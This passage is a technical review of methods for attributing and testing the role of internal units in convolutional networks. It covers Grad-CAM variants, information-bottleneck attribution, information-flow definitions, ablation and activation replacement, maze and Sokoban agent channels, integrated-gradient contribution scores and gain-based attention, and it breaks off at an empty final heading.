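Researchers sometimes apply Grad-CAM to the middle layers of a network. In *Neuron Abandoning Attention Flow*, Liao, Gao and Zhang (2024) object that many active units in these layers play no part in the decision, for example because max pooling discarded their values or a later ReLU blocked their effect. They call these units abandoned and try to remove them from each layer's map.

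The method starts from the activations in the last layer and works backwards by inverting each operation. For max pooling, it returns each value to the position it came from and puts zeros in the other positions. For ReLU, it copies the output, so it reconstructs negative inputs as zero. It treats a convolution as a set of linear equations and solves them for the inputs. It then multiplies each reconstructed activation by a coefficient that measures its importance to the class score, sums over channels and sets negative results to zero.

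Solving the equations can change the activations of units that did contribute. Suppose x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, and the next layer computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ = 4 and y₂ = x₂ − x₁ = −2. The ReLU turns y₂ into 0, and the network's output is y₁, so the two inputs contribute 3 and 1. Working backwards from 4 and 0 removes the blocked unit y₂ but gives x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 2. Both have a gradient of 1, so the map shows them as equal.

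The published formulas have other problems. The inversion needs at least as many outputs as inputs, so when a layer has too few outputs, Liao and colleagues combine it with later layers until there are enough. Combining layers doesn't always work. For an image 224 pixels across, the first stage of ResNet-50 outputs 256 channels of 56 by 56 units, or 802,816 values, and no later layer has that many. The formula for the coefficients also differentiates the next layer's coefficients rather than the class score. In a ReLU network with a linear readout, this would give zero almost everywhere, so the software presumably uses ordinary gradients.

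Even a correct version could miss a unit that affects a decision by keeping another unit inactive. For example, if h = ReLU(x − 5n) with x = 4 and n = 1, the gate is closed and h is 0. The method would treat both inputs as abandoned if they had no other route to the output, but silencing n would raise h to 4.

Liao and colleagues (2024) report that in ResNet-50, the early maps highlight the object's edges and scattered parts of the background. In deeper layers, the highlighted area grows to cover the object and the background fades. They compare this network with two versions that add explicit attention modules, CBAM and BAM. With CBAM, attention reportedly spreads more widely and later settles on more parts of the object. With BAM, it breaks up in the second stage and then spreads to parts such as the head. The final-layer maps look similar for all three networks, so they argue that the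 modules' effects are visible only in the inner layers.

The evidence for this consists of example images. Liao and colleagues do not report silencing units, covering highlighted regions or measuring the maps' accuracy in any other way. They take the scattered Grad-CAM maps of the middle layers as a sign of error, but a network may well use scattered features there. The comparison between networks is also uneven, because the plain ResNet-50 in the images was trained differently from the two networks with attention modules. It has an accuracy of 79.26 per cent, while the baseline for the modules has 75.44 per cent, which rises to 77.34 with CBAM and 75.98 with BAM. Either the training or the lack of a module could explain the different maps.

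One could test this directly by silencing the middle-layer units that the method labels as abandoned, then silencing the same number of active units that it keeps, and comparing how much the output changes in each case.

### Information-bottleneck attribution

Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, intervene on the activations of one layer. They replace as much of the layer's signal as possible with noise while keeping the class probability high. If R is a unit's activation, they pass on

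Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε

where ε is normally distributed noise with the mean and variance that the unit has over many images. With λ = 1 the activation gets through unchanged, and with λ = 0 the next layer receives only noise. The search adjusts λ for every unit to minimise

classification loss + β × information passed

The constant β sets how heavily the method penalizes information. The search begins with λ close to 1 everywhere and takes ten steps, each averaging over ten noisy copies. Schulz and colleagues also smooth λ over neighbouring positions, because pooling and similar steps skip some positions, which would otherwise create a grid pattern in the masks. In an alternative version, a second network learns to predict λ for any image.

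To measure information, they compare the distribution of Z for this image with the distribution it would have if it were pure noise. Let r be the unit's activation in standard deviations above its mean. The difference between the two distributions, in bits, is then

[ (1 − λ)² + λ²r² − 1 − ln (1 − λ)² ] / (2 ln 2)

For r = 2, the information is 0 bits at λ = 0, about 1.2 bits at λ = 0.5 and about 4.9 bits at λ = 0.9. An activation at its usual level (r = 0) carries less, about 0.5 bits at λ = 0.5. Summing the bits over channels gives the map. In one example, the faces of some monkeys receive up to 3 bits per pixel, while a tree receives almost none.

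Rescaling a channel doesn't affect the result, because the formula uses standardised activations. The result does depend on the later layers, since the search checks their output at every step. The method also captures inhibition. Suppose that in the gate h = ReLU(x − 5n), x is 4 and n is 0 in this image, but n is 1 in half of all images. Replacing n with noise around its mean of 0.5 would lower h from 4 to about 1.5, so the search has to let through the information that n is 0. Excitation backprop would assign nothing to n. However, an inhibitory input that only subtracts evidence would also receive bits, so the map can't distinguish it from a gate.

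The number of bits is an upper limit on the average information that passes, because the calculation treats the units as independent and so counts shared information more than once. Schulz and colleagues conclude that a region with zero bits is not necessary for the prediction, but add that the network may still use it when there is no noise. For example, if either of two dogs in a photograph is enough for the label "dog", the search may keep only one of them.

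Regions that count against the class also tend to disappear. After the search, the network usually predicts the class with a probability close to 1. Schulz and colleagues take this to mean that the noise removed only negative evidence. A region can therefore have zero bits even though it lowers the score in the normal network. The bits also depend on β and the layer, so they can be compared between images only if those two settings stay the same.

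In their 2020 tests, Schulz and colleagues divided images into tiles and removed them in two orders, most important first and least important first. A good map should make the class probability fall quickly in the first case and slowly in the second, and the score is the area between the two curves. They also measured how many of the highest-ranked pixels lay inside a box around the object. The table gives the results for tiles 8 pixels across and for the boxes:

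| Method | Tiles, ResNet-50 | Tiles, VGG-16 | Box, ResNet-50 | Box, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.536 | 0.510 | 0.465 | 0.399 |
| Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation | 0.565 | 0.555 | 0.468 | 0.419 |
| Information bottleneck, β = 10/k | 0.572 | 0.582 | 0.620 | 0.593 |

Here k is the number of units in the layer. The bottleneck's lead in the tile test is small for ResNet-50 and vanishes with tiles 14 pixels across (0.571 against 0.577). The lead may also be partly due to tuning, because Schulz and colleagues chose their own method's settings by their score in this test but used the original authors' recommended settings for the other methods. The lead in the box test is much larger, but that test only measures whether a map locates the object.

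### A definition based on a message

In *Information Flow in Computational Systems*, Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover (2019) first choose the variable that the information is about, such as whether the image contains a cat. They call this variable the message, M, and ask which connections carry information about it as the input varies. The framework comes from neuroscience but covers any network whose parts pass signals forward.

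The obvious definition is that a connection carries information about M if its signal depends on M. An example with three bits shows why this fails. M and Z are independent coin flips, and "exclusive or" is 1 if exactly one of them is 1:

| M | Z | M exclusive-or Z |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose one unit sends a random bit Z and another sends M exclusive-or Z, where M is the message bit. Each signal is 1 half the time whatever M is, so neither alone carries information about M. But a unit that receives both can recover M exactly by applying exclusive-or again. If we count information as flowing only through units that individually carry information about M, the message disappears in one layer and reappears in the next. This could happen in a convolutional network, since ReLU units can compute M exclusive-or Z as ReLU(M + Z) − 2 ReLU(M + Z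 − 1). Ranking individual channels by their correlation with M would miss both units.

Venkatesh and colleagues therefore define flow jointly. Let X(E) be the signal on connection E. Information about M flows on E if there is some set S of other connections at the same stage, possibly empty, for which

I( M ; X(E) | X(S) ) > 0

I is the conditional mutual information, the number of bits X(E) adds to what we know about M when we already know the signals in S. In the example, Z alone gives 0 bits about M, but it gives 1 bit once we know M exclusive-or Z, so both connections carry flow. S can't always be all the other connections, because if two connections carried Z and two carried M exclusive-or Z, each of the four would add nothing to the other three, and we would again miss the flow.

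With this definition, they prove that if a unit's outgoing signals depend on M, an unbroken path of connections with flow runs from the input to that unit. However, flow can also begin at a unit that never received any information about M, such as one that generates Z at random. They call such units orphans. A measure based only on observation can't avoid orphans, because Z and M exclusive-or Z have the same statistics and observation alone can't distinguish them.

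Under this definition, whether a cue counts as part of the flow can depend on which layer we examine, even though its role in the network is the same. Consider the gate h = ReLU(x + 5c − 5), where the message x is 0 or 4 with equal probability and the cue c is an independent coin flip, 0 or 1. In the layer that contains x and c, the cue carries no flow about x, because it is independent of x and adds no information once x is known. The next layer contains h and a copy of c. If h is 0, then c = 1 implies that x is 0, while c = 0 leaves x uncertain. Given h, the copy therefore carries about 0.19 bits of information about x on average.

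### Testing flow against pruning

Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues (2021), in *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?*, tested whether flow predicts the effect of removing a connection. They first explain why it might not. A unit can carry a lot of information about the message but have no outgoing weights, so pruning it changes nothing. Conversely, a unit that gates the message can carry no flow about it, as c does beside x, yet pruning it can change how the output depends on the message.

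For each unit, they took the largest conditional mutual information over all sets S of units in the same layer. They scored each outgoing connection by multiplying this value by the absolute value of the connection's weight, a step they describe as heuristic. They used two messages, the correct label and an attribute that the network should ignore, such as a person's sex when it predicts income from census data. For each connection, they set the weight to zero and recorded the change in accuracy and in bias, meaning how much the output reveals about the attribute.

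All the networks were fully connected and very small. Each row of the table covers 100 trained networks and gives the correlation between a connection's flow and the change after its removal, for successive layers of connections. A negative correlation means that removing connections with more flow caused larger falls.

| Data | Hidden layers | Label flow and accuracy | Attribute flow and bias |
|---|---|---|---|
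| Synthetic | One of 3 units | −0.35, −0.20 | −0.47, −0.03 |
| Census | One of 3 units | −0.77, −0.11 | −0.52, −0.18 |
| Census, more features | Two of 3 units | −0.57, −0.51, −0.04 | −0.62, −0.48, −0.10 |
| Handwritten digits | Five of 6 units | −0.12, −0.19, −0.11, −0.02, +0.03 | −0.04, −0.09, −0.04, +0.03, +0.12 |

(For the digits, the table leaves out the connections from the pixels.)

Venkatesh and colleagues answer yes to the question in their title. Results from the smallest networks support this well, at least in the first layer, where the best correlation accounts for 59 per cent of the variance. They also weakened the connections with the most attribute flow relative to label flow. On the synthetic data, this reduced bias by almost 10 percentage points and accuracy by about 2. On the census data, ranking connections this way gave a better trade-off between bias and accuracy than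 choosing them at random. But the score for a connection includes its weight, and they don't report how well weight size alone would have predicted the effects.

In the digit network, the strongest correlation accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variance. Venkatesh and colleagues suggest this is because removing one connection hardly matters in a larger network. Their measurement may also be part of the reason, because for this network they switched to a fast, correlation-based estimate of mutual information that had given erratic results on the nonlinear synthetic data. In the exclusive-or example, that estimate would show no flow on either connection, because M, Z and M exclusive-or Z are pairwise uncorrelated, even though the definition of flow was designed to detect this case.

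The 2021 results don't extend to convolutional networks. The correlations were already close to zero with five layers of six units, and convolution makes the problem harder because each filter weight acts at every position, so removing one changes many connections at once. There are also too many possible sets S to check. Even if we reduce each channel to a single number, a layer of 512 channels has 2⁵¹¹ sets for every channel. The calculation is feasible for a few units that a researcher already suspects of acting as a cue and a feature, and silencing those units would then show whether the suspicion is right.

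## Silencing, replacing and scoring internal units

A flow score or a correlation can suggest which units matter, but testing this requires intervening on a unit, a channel or a group of channels. The result depends partly on what value researchers set the activation to.

### Zero, the mean, or a value from another image

Suppose a unit u has an activation of 12 for photographs with a dog and 10 for photographs without one, in equal numbers, and the output is ReLU(u − 8). The output is 4 with a dog and 2 without. For a photograph with a dog, the three usual interventions give:

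| New value of u | Output | Fall from 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 11, its mean over all photographs | 3 | 1 |
| 10, its value for a photograph without a dog | 2 | 2 |

Activation replacement correctly attributes 2 of the 4 to the dog. Setting u to zero overstates the dog's effect because it also removes the 10 that the unit contributes for every photograph. Setting u to its mean understates the effect, since half of the photographs used to compute that mean contain dogs.

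Zero is a better choice than the mean for a unit that is silent on most images. If a unit is 8 on a tenth of images and 0 on the rest, its mean is 0.8, a value it never takes. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), Morcos, Barrett and colleagues compared the two choices by silencing more and more channels in networks trained on CIFAR-10. Setting channels to their means did more damage than setting them to zero. The paper doesn't explain why, but giving many silent channels a small positive value may add a weak signal for many absent features to every image.

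Replacement also works on a silent unit. In the gate h = ReLU(x + 5c − 5), the unit c is silent when the image has no cue. Setting c to the value it takes on an image with the cue opens the gate. Pasting the cue into the image also opens the gate, but it changes every other unit that responds to the cue.

The disadvantage of replacing a unit's activation is that the other units keep their values from the original image, so later layers may receive a combination that no real image produces. This mismatch could itself change the output. Replacing the activation with one from an image that shares the property of interest is a useful control because it should change the output little.

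### Restoring one activation

Researchers can also run the test in reverse. They alter the image so that the output falls, then put back one unit's original activation and leave the rest of the altered run as it is. The share of the output that returns is

(restored output − altered output) / (original output − altered output)

For the gate with x = 4 and the cue present, deleting the cue from the image lowers h from 4 to 0. Restoring c brings h back to 4, so its restored share is 1, while restoring x has no effect because the deletion never changed x. Restoration therefore identifies the units that carry the effect of a particular alteration, and these can differ from one alteration to another.

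The share of the original score that restoring a unit recovers can exceed 100 per cent. If one unit adds 6 to a score and another subtracts 2, the original score is 4. If blanking the image silences both units and brings the score to 0, restoring only the first raises it to 6, which is 150 per cent of the original.

### Two copies of the same signal

Suppose units a and b both equal 4 and the output is a + b, capped at 4. (ReLU units can compute this as a + b − ReLU(a + b − 4).) Silencing either unit leaves the output at 4, so testing the units one at a time would suggest that neither matters. Silencing both brings it to 0. The gate behaves in the opposite way:

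| | Gate, which needs both x and c | Copies, where a or b is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Original output | 4 | 4 |
| Silence one unit | 0 | 4 |
| Silence both units | 0 | 0 |
| Alter the image so that both are 0, then restore one | 0 | 4 |

Ablating single units finds only the two parts of the gate, and restoring single units finds only the two copies, so it is worth doing both.

Joint ablation finds the copies only if it silences both. A layer of 512 channels has 130,816 pairs, and silencing a random tenth of the channels would include both channels of a given pair only about 1 per cent of the time. A greedy search, which silences the unit whose loss does the most damage and then repeats the process, can also fail, because silencing either copy alone seems to have no effect.

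Morcos and colleagues found indirect evidence that trained networks contain such copies. Dropout is a training technique that silences a random fraction of units at each step, and they reasoned that a network could withstand this by making just enough copies of each signal. They trained fully connected networks on handwritten digits with random labels, which a network can only memorise, and silenced 10, 20 or 30 per cent of units during training. When they silenced units after training, the networks lost little accuracy until the silenced share reached the share used in training. Beyond that, they lost accuracy much faster than networks trained on the true labels. This fits the copying explanation, although the experiment didn't look for the copies directly.

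How much a single ablation reveals also depends on the network. Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks with the same architecture on CIFAR-10, and the five that generalised best tolerated more silencing than the five that generalised worst. Batch normalisation also made networks more tolerant. A small effect from silencing one channel is therefore weaker evidence that the channel is unimportant in a well-trained modern network than in a fragile one.

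### Class selectivity and the damage from ablation

A quicker way to choose important units would be to pick the ones with the clearest tuning. Morcos and colleagues measured a channel's tuning to classes with the index

selectivity = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂)

where μ₁ is the channel's mean activation on the class that activates it most, and μ₂ is its mean over all other classes. A channel with means of 6 and 2 scores 0.5, and a channel that responds to one class only scores 1.

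This index predicted the damage from ablation poorly in their 2018 experiments. In a fully connected network trained on handwritten digits, its rank correlation with the damage was 0.095. On CIFAR-10, the negative correlation came mostly from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relation. A channel with a little information about every class would have a low index, but replacing the index with mutual information gave similar results.

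Zhou, Sun and colleagues replied the same year with *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, which gave examples of the damage to particular classes. One channel in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to classify 365 kinds of scene responded to beds. Silencing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. A 23-point loss on one of 365 classes lowers the average by only 0.06 points. Silencing another channel, which responded to waterfalls, lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

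Silencing a single channel caused a fall of over 10 points in at least one class for more than half of the channels in that layer. The largest fall across 365 classes would be above zero even if silencing a channel changed answers at random, so this figure needs a control. As a control, Zhou, Sun and colleagues silenced random mixtures of channels. The largest falls were smaller for the mixtures than for single channels, which suggests that single channels specialise.

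They also ran a greedy search for the channels whose silencing most reduced accuracy on each class. Silencing the top five lowered accuracy on the class by about 28 per cent on average, and silencing the top ten lowered it by more than 40 per cent. Silencing random channels had a negligible effect. Part of this gap is due to selection, because the search chose channels by how much silencing them reduced accuracy.

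Tuning did help to predict which class would be worst affected. A classifier that used each channel's selectivity for every class correctly identified the worst-affected class for 38 per cent of channels in networks it had not seen. Random guessing among the 365 classes would be right less than 1 per cent of the time. The correlation between a channel's activation and each class's probability predicted the class equally well. This is better evidence for correlation than the resampling experiments gave, but Zhou, Sun and colleagues computed the correlation over many different photographs, not over noisy copies of one.

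Not every unit specialises in this way. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that some units mattered for most classes, some for a few, and some for none.

Ablation can only show what a trained network uses, and the network might have learned the task without it. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes experiments that penalised class selectivity during training. The networks did not need class selectivity, and in some cases learning it made them perform worse. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that selectivity matters for learning in the first passes through the training data.

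A search for selective units could also miss a gate's cue unit, because that unit's selectivity is 0 if the cue appears equally often with every class.

### The channels that track the cheese

A convolutional network that controls an agent makes a good test case because changes inside it can have effects that are easy to predict and see. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network with 15 convolutional layers that moves an agent through a maze towards a piece of cheese. Other researchers had trained the network on mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

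In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner divide, the agent reached the cheese 71.4 per cent of the time. A statistical model using three distances predicted with 82.4 per cent accuracy whether it would reach the cheese. One of these, the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, improved the predictions even when the model also included the number of steps, which is all an ideal maze solver would use. The cheese seems to affect the network less the further away it is in the image.

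To find the units responsible, Mini and colleagues examined a layer about halfway through the network, with 128 channels of 16 by 16 units. They looked at activations for mazes with the cheese in different places and found 11 channels whose activity moved with the cheese, which showed only what those channels respond to.

They then ran the network on a second maze and copied the activations of the 11 channels into the run for the first maze. If these channels carry only the location of the cheese, the swap should redirect the agent when the cheese is elsewhere in the second maze and change nothing when it is in the same place. Over 200 mazes, the most likely move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was elsewhere and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. Location therefore explains much of the effect, but the channels also carry something else that the network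 uses.

A separate test on 30 mazes included random channels as a control. The table gives the average change in the probabilities of the agent's moves, over all the open squares of a maze:

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 chosen channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The location of the cheese mattered only for the chosen channels, as expected. But those channels had 70 per cent of their effect even when the location was the same, so on this measure most of the effect came from something else. All the changes are small, perhaps because most squares in a maze leave only one sensible move. Mini and colleagues concede that the result is weaker than their hypothesis predicts, and suggest that they may have picked channels with unusually large effects of every kind.

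### Redirecting the agent

Mini and colleagues also edited the channels by hand. When they set just one of the layer's 32,768 units, in channel 55, to 5.5, the agent often ignored the real cheese and walked to the matching part of the maze. They had tuned the value on one maze, and the edit failed for some target squares.

To measure how far this worked, they removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn, and calculated the probability that the agent would walk straight there. Longer paths are less likely simply because they have more steps, so they took the geometric mean over the t moves:

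(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t)

On mazes of 13 by 13 squares, this averaged 0.647 for the edit to channel 55 and 0.695 for a smaller edit to all 11 channels at once. If every move had a probability of 0.647, the agent would walk straight to a square ten moves away only 1.3 per cent of the time, or 2.6 per cent with 0.695, though it might also get there after a wrong turn.

Editing made the agent more likely to reach the target square at every distance from its usual route to the corner, but less so as that distance grew. Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than any edit. The network must therefore also use units outside the 11 channels to locate the cheese, so silencing only those channels could understate how much the network relies on the cheese's location.

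Mini and colleagues also edited the whole layer. They recorded its activations at the agent's starting square with and without the cheese, then subtracted the difference from the layer as the agent moved. In 100 mazes, this made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the fork. At the starting square, the agent is certain to act as if there were no cheese, because subtracting the difference leaves exactly the activations for a maze without cheese. The edit is informative at other squares and in other mazes, where subtracting the same difference still worked if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. Adding the difference had no effect on cheese-seeking, so it doesn't work as a two-way control on how strongly the agent seeks the cheese.

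These experiments are good evidence that the channels influence where the agent goes, but they don't establish that the channels are an attention-like signal. That is plausible, since a wall near the cheese should matter more than one far from it. One could test it by editing the channel to point towards a wall, then away from it, and measuring in each case how much adding or removing the wall changes the agent's moves.

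### Planned moves in Sokoban

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) reports stronger results for another kind of agent, a convolutional network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban and keeps a memory from one move to the next. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets, and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Bush and colleagues trained simple linear decoders to predict, from the activations at each square of the board, which way the agent would later push a box off that square. These decoders did far better than ones trained on the picture of the board. To check that the network used this information, Bush and colleagues also altered the decoded plans, and report that this steered the agent.

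Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that individual channels hold the plan in a network of the same design, so no decoder is needed to read it. For example, high activity at a square in a "right" channel means a box on that square will go right. They inspected the network's 96 memory channels and classified 59 as holding planned paths.

Their ablation is more careful than setting a channel to zero. They erased the channel's stored value and let the network recompute it from the current board, which removes the channel's memory but keeps its response to that board. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the share of puzzles solved by 57.6 per cent, and erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 per cent. To compare groups of equal size, they also erased 37 random path channels, which lowered the share by 41.3 per cent.

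Taufeeque and colleagues then edited channels in 10,000 situations to make the agent choose a different move. Editing the channels for box and agent movement succeeded 88.1 per cent of the time, compared with 82.5 per cent for editing through decoders for box movement, as in earlier work. Editing the channels that hold only the next move succeeded 98.9 or 99.7 per cent of the time, depending on the group of channels, but this is less impressive because those channels sit just before the output. Labelling the channels automatically gave similar results in four other networks trained from different starting weights.

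The weights between these channels also suggest a signal similar to attention. When planned paths conflict, the channels with stronger activity suppress the others, so a path's effect on the agent depends on the activity of the channels for competing paths.

### Contribution scores from integrated gradients

Interventions take one run per unit per image, which requires a lot of computation for thousands of channels and many photographs. In March 2026, Melander and colleagues proposed CODEC (contribution decomposition), which scores all the units in a layer at once and then searches for groups that act together.

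The scores come from integrated gradients, a method that researchers usually apply to pixels. It starts from a baseline, such as a blank image, and fades the photograph in. At each step, it multiplies the small change in a unit's activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that unit, and it adds up the products. If α runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the full photograph), the contribution of unit j to the output y is

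C(j) = ∫₀¹ (∂y/∂hⱼ) × (dhⱼ/dα) dα

The contributions of all units in a layer add up to the difference between the outputs for the photograph and the baseline. The simpler score, which multiplies the activation by the gradient at the full photograph, does not add up to this difference.

In the gate with x = 4 and the cue present, suppose x and c both grow in proportion to α. Then h = ReLU(9α − 5), which stays at 0 until α reaches 5/9. Over the remaining 4/9 of the path, the gradient is 1 for x and 5 for c. The contributions are 4 × 4/9 = 1.8 for x and 5 × 4/9 = 2.2 for c, which add up to the output of 4. Melander and colleagues approximated the integral with ten steps, which would give 2 and 2.5 here and overestimate the total by about 12 per cent.

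They applied this to 16 layers of a ResNet-50 on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using each image's highest class score as the output. Running ten steps for every image and layer took about four hours on one graphics processor. They then summed each channel's contributions over all positions to get one number per channel and image.

The contributions were sparser than the activations in every layer and became sparser with depth, so a few channels account for most of each class score. The measure of sparsity was the Hoyer index, which is 0 if all channels have equal values and 1 if only one is nonzero. The comparison with activations is less clear, because rescaling a channel changes the sparsity of the activations but not of the contributions.

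Many active units lowered the class score. In early layers, channels that strongly raised the score at some positions also tended to strongly lower it at others. This relation was weaker in later layers.

### Modes and the ablations they guide

Melander and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the contributions to find groups of channels that act together. This is a small network that rebuilds each image's list of channel contributions as a weighted sum of patterns, which they call modes, using as few as it can. The autoencoder had three times as many modes as channels, and its reconstruction accounted for 85 per cent of the variance on average, compared with 84 per cent for the same procedure on activations.

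They trained the modes without class labels, then checked which mode was most active for each class. Modes built from contributions matched classes better than modes built from activations, especially in the middle layers. They then silenced the channels with the largest weights in the best-matching mode and measured accuracy on the target class and on a random other class. For the class "black widow", silencing 2 per cent of the channels greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. In the reverse test, a network that kept only the chosen channels could still recognise the target class and little else.

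Across the 1,000 classes, choosing channels to ablate worked better with modes built from contributions than with modes built from activations, and fewer channels had to be ablated to remove a class completely. This might be only because the contribution modes match the classes better, in which case we could conclude little about influence from the result.

Melander and colleagues also tested a vision transformer, an image classifier with explicit attention. Activation modes matched the classes better than contribution modes did in two of the three kinds of layer examined, but they still guided ablation worse. In one kind of layer, in the deeper half of the network, silencing the channels selected from activation modes harmed other classes more than the target class. Contributions evidently carry information about influence that activations lack, although the ablations worked less well in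 this network than in ResNet-50.

The comparison doesn't show that the autoencoder or the integration is necessary. Contributions should outperform activations anyway, because only contributions include the gradient of the output. A stronger baseline would be to silence the channels with the highest average contributions to a class, without using modes, or to rank channels by activation times gradient, as the pruning work did in 2016.

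The modes also leave out suppression, because Melander and colleagues measured negative contributions but built the modes from positive ones only. A unit that acts by inhibiting other units can therefore have a clear negative contribution and still be missing from every mode.

### Whether contribution scores measure causes

Melander and colleagues call the contribution a "direct causal measure". This is partly justified, because a unit with no outgoing connections gets a score of zero, even though it could rank first by correlation.

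But the score adds up small effects along a path on which all the units change together, and most of that path consists of faint images unlike anything in the training data. Silencing one unit in the full image is a different intervention. The table compares them for four small circuits, assuming again that every unit grows in proportion to α:

| Circuit | Output | Activation × gradient | Integrated gradients | Effect of silencing one unit |
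|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open gate, x = 4 and c = 1 | 4 | 4 and 5 | 1.8 and 2.2 | Falls by 4 for either |
| Copies, a = b = 4, sum capped at 4 | 4 | 0 and 0 | 2 and 2 | None |
| Closed gate, x = 4 and c = 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | None |
| s − 2 ReLU(s − 4), where s = a + b and a = b = 3 | 2 | −3 and −3 | 1 and 1 | Rises by 1 for either |

Integrated gradients handle the copies better than single ablations do. They give credit to both units, even though silencing either one alone has no effect, because they include the early part of the path, before the sum reaches its cap. With the closed gate, they give the cue no credit, although setting c to 1 would raise the output by 4.

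In the last circuit, even the sign of a unit's contribution fails to predict the effect of silencing it. The output rises with s up to 4 and falls after that. Each unit gets a contribution of +1 because the output is higher for the full image than for the blank one, but silencing either unit raises the output from 2 to 3. Melander and colleagues suggest that a positive contribution predicts a fall in output after ablation. That may usually hold in trained networks, but it doesn't follow from the formula.

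Because the ablations are interventions, they support the claim for groups of channels and whole classes. Testing it for single channels and single images would require silencing each channel in a layer in turn and comparing the change in the class score with the channel's contribution. With 2,048 channels and 100 photographs, this takes 204,800 runs, which is feasible for one layer.

Contributions from a single image can't identify a gate either. The scores of 1.8 and 2.2 would be the same if the output were the sum of two units with those values. Comparing images is more useful. The contribution of x = 4 is 1.8 with the cue and 0 without it, whereas in the sum x + 2c it is 4 in both cases. If a unit's contribution changes while its activation stays the same, something else in the network must be influencing that contribution.

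Melander and colleagues come closest to this in their analysis of small convolutional networks that predict how the retina's output cells respond to natural scenes. They calculated how sensitive a model cell was to each part of the scene at a given moment. This pattern of sensitivity changed over time and with the combination of active modes. The changes are direct evidence that some inputs alter the effect of others. Their link to particular modes is still a correlation, which one could test by silencing one mode's channels and checking whether the pattern stops changing.

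## Adding a known attention signal to a trained network

Nobody knows in advance which units of a plain convolutional network carry an attention-like signal, if any do, so there is no known answer to check a method against. Some neuroscientists avoid this problem by adding the signal to a trained network themselves. They multiply chosen activations by chosen factors (gains) and measure how the network's performance changes. Because they know the gains, they can also check whether someone could infer them from recordings of the network's activity alone.

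Adding a gain leaves the outgoing weights unchanged, unlike the harmless rescaling described earlier, so doubling a channel's activation doubles its input to the next layer.

### The feature similarity gain model

In 2018, Lindsay and Miller tested the feature similarity gain model, a neuroscience theory proposed by Treue and Martínez-Trujillo. According to this model, when an animal attends to a feature such as a colour, each neuron's activity rises or falls in proportion to how much the neuron prefers that feature. This happens across the whole visual field, regardless of where the animal expects the feature to appear.

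To apply the model to VGG-16, Lindsay and Miller multiplied all the units of a channel by the same factor:

x(l, k, i, j) = (1 + β f(l, k, c)) × ReLU( I(l, k, i, j) )

Here I is the unit's summed input, f is the channel's standardised tuning to the attended category c, and β is the strength of attention. With β = 0.75, which was roughly the best strength in the later layers, a channel with a tuning value of 0.4 gets a gain of 1.3, and one with −0.4 gets 0.7. The tuning values averaged 0.38 in magnitude, so this strength changed activity by 28.5 per cent on average.

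They replaced the network's final layer with 20 detectors, each for one category such as "toaster" or "bathtub", and trained the detectors on ordinary photographs. They then tested them on harder images. Some merged two photographs by halving their pixel values and adding them, and others showed four small photographs in a grid. Without any gain, the detectors were right 64.4 per cent of the time on merged images and 55.6 per cent on grids, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

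Applying the gain in the thirteenth and last convolutional layer raised these figures by 18.8 and 22.8 points, to about 83 and 78 per cent. These are best cases, because Lindsay and Miller used the strength that worked best for each layer and category. The benefit was smaller in earlier layers, and applying the gain in all layers at once worked no better than applying it in one. The benefit depends on which channels get which gain, since reversing the sign of the tuning values made performance worse and a control with nonspecific scaling did not help.

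### Gain by tuning and gain by gradient

Lindsay and Miller also set the gains from gradients instead of tuning. Using images they kept out of the test, they calculated how each channel's activation would have to change to correct the detector's mistakes. They divided these values by the largest in the layer and substituted them for f in the formula.

In the last layers, both kinds of gain reached the same peak. Gradient-based gain did significantly better in the middle layers (5 to 8 for merged images and 5 to 9 for grids). The difference in the first four layers was not significant.

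Tuning works in the late layers because it agrees better with the gradients there. Further from the output, amplifying the channels that prefer a category does not necessarily amplify the channels that prefer it in the next layer. As an invented example, suppose a later "dog" channel computes ReLU(A − B), and a photograph of a dog gives A = 5 and B = 3. Both channels prefer dogs, but B does so more strongly, with a tuning value of 0.8 compared with 0.2 for A. The gradient is 1 for A and −1 for B. With β = 0.5, the two kinds of gain give:

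| | A | B | "Dog" channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gain | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Gain by tuning | 5.5 | 4.2 | 1.3 |
| Gain by gradient | 7.5 | 1.5 | 6 |

Using tuning to direct attention to dogs weakens the "dog" channel, because the channel that most strongly prefers dogs inhibits it. Nobody could predict this from the responses of A and B alone, however many photographs they used. Researchers found the same mismatch between tuning and influence when they silenced class-selective channels, but here it affects whether an attention signal works at all.

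The result was similar when the detectors had the simpler task of finding a striped pattern of a given orientation. Tuning-based gain helped most in layer 10, where it added 14.4 points, even though channels are most sharply tuned to orientation in the middle layers. The layer with the sharpest tuning is therefore not necessarily the best place to apply attention.

### Recovering the gain from recordings

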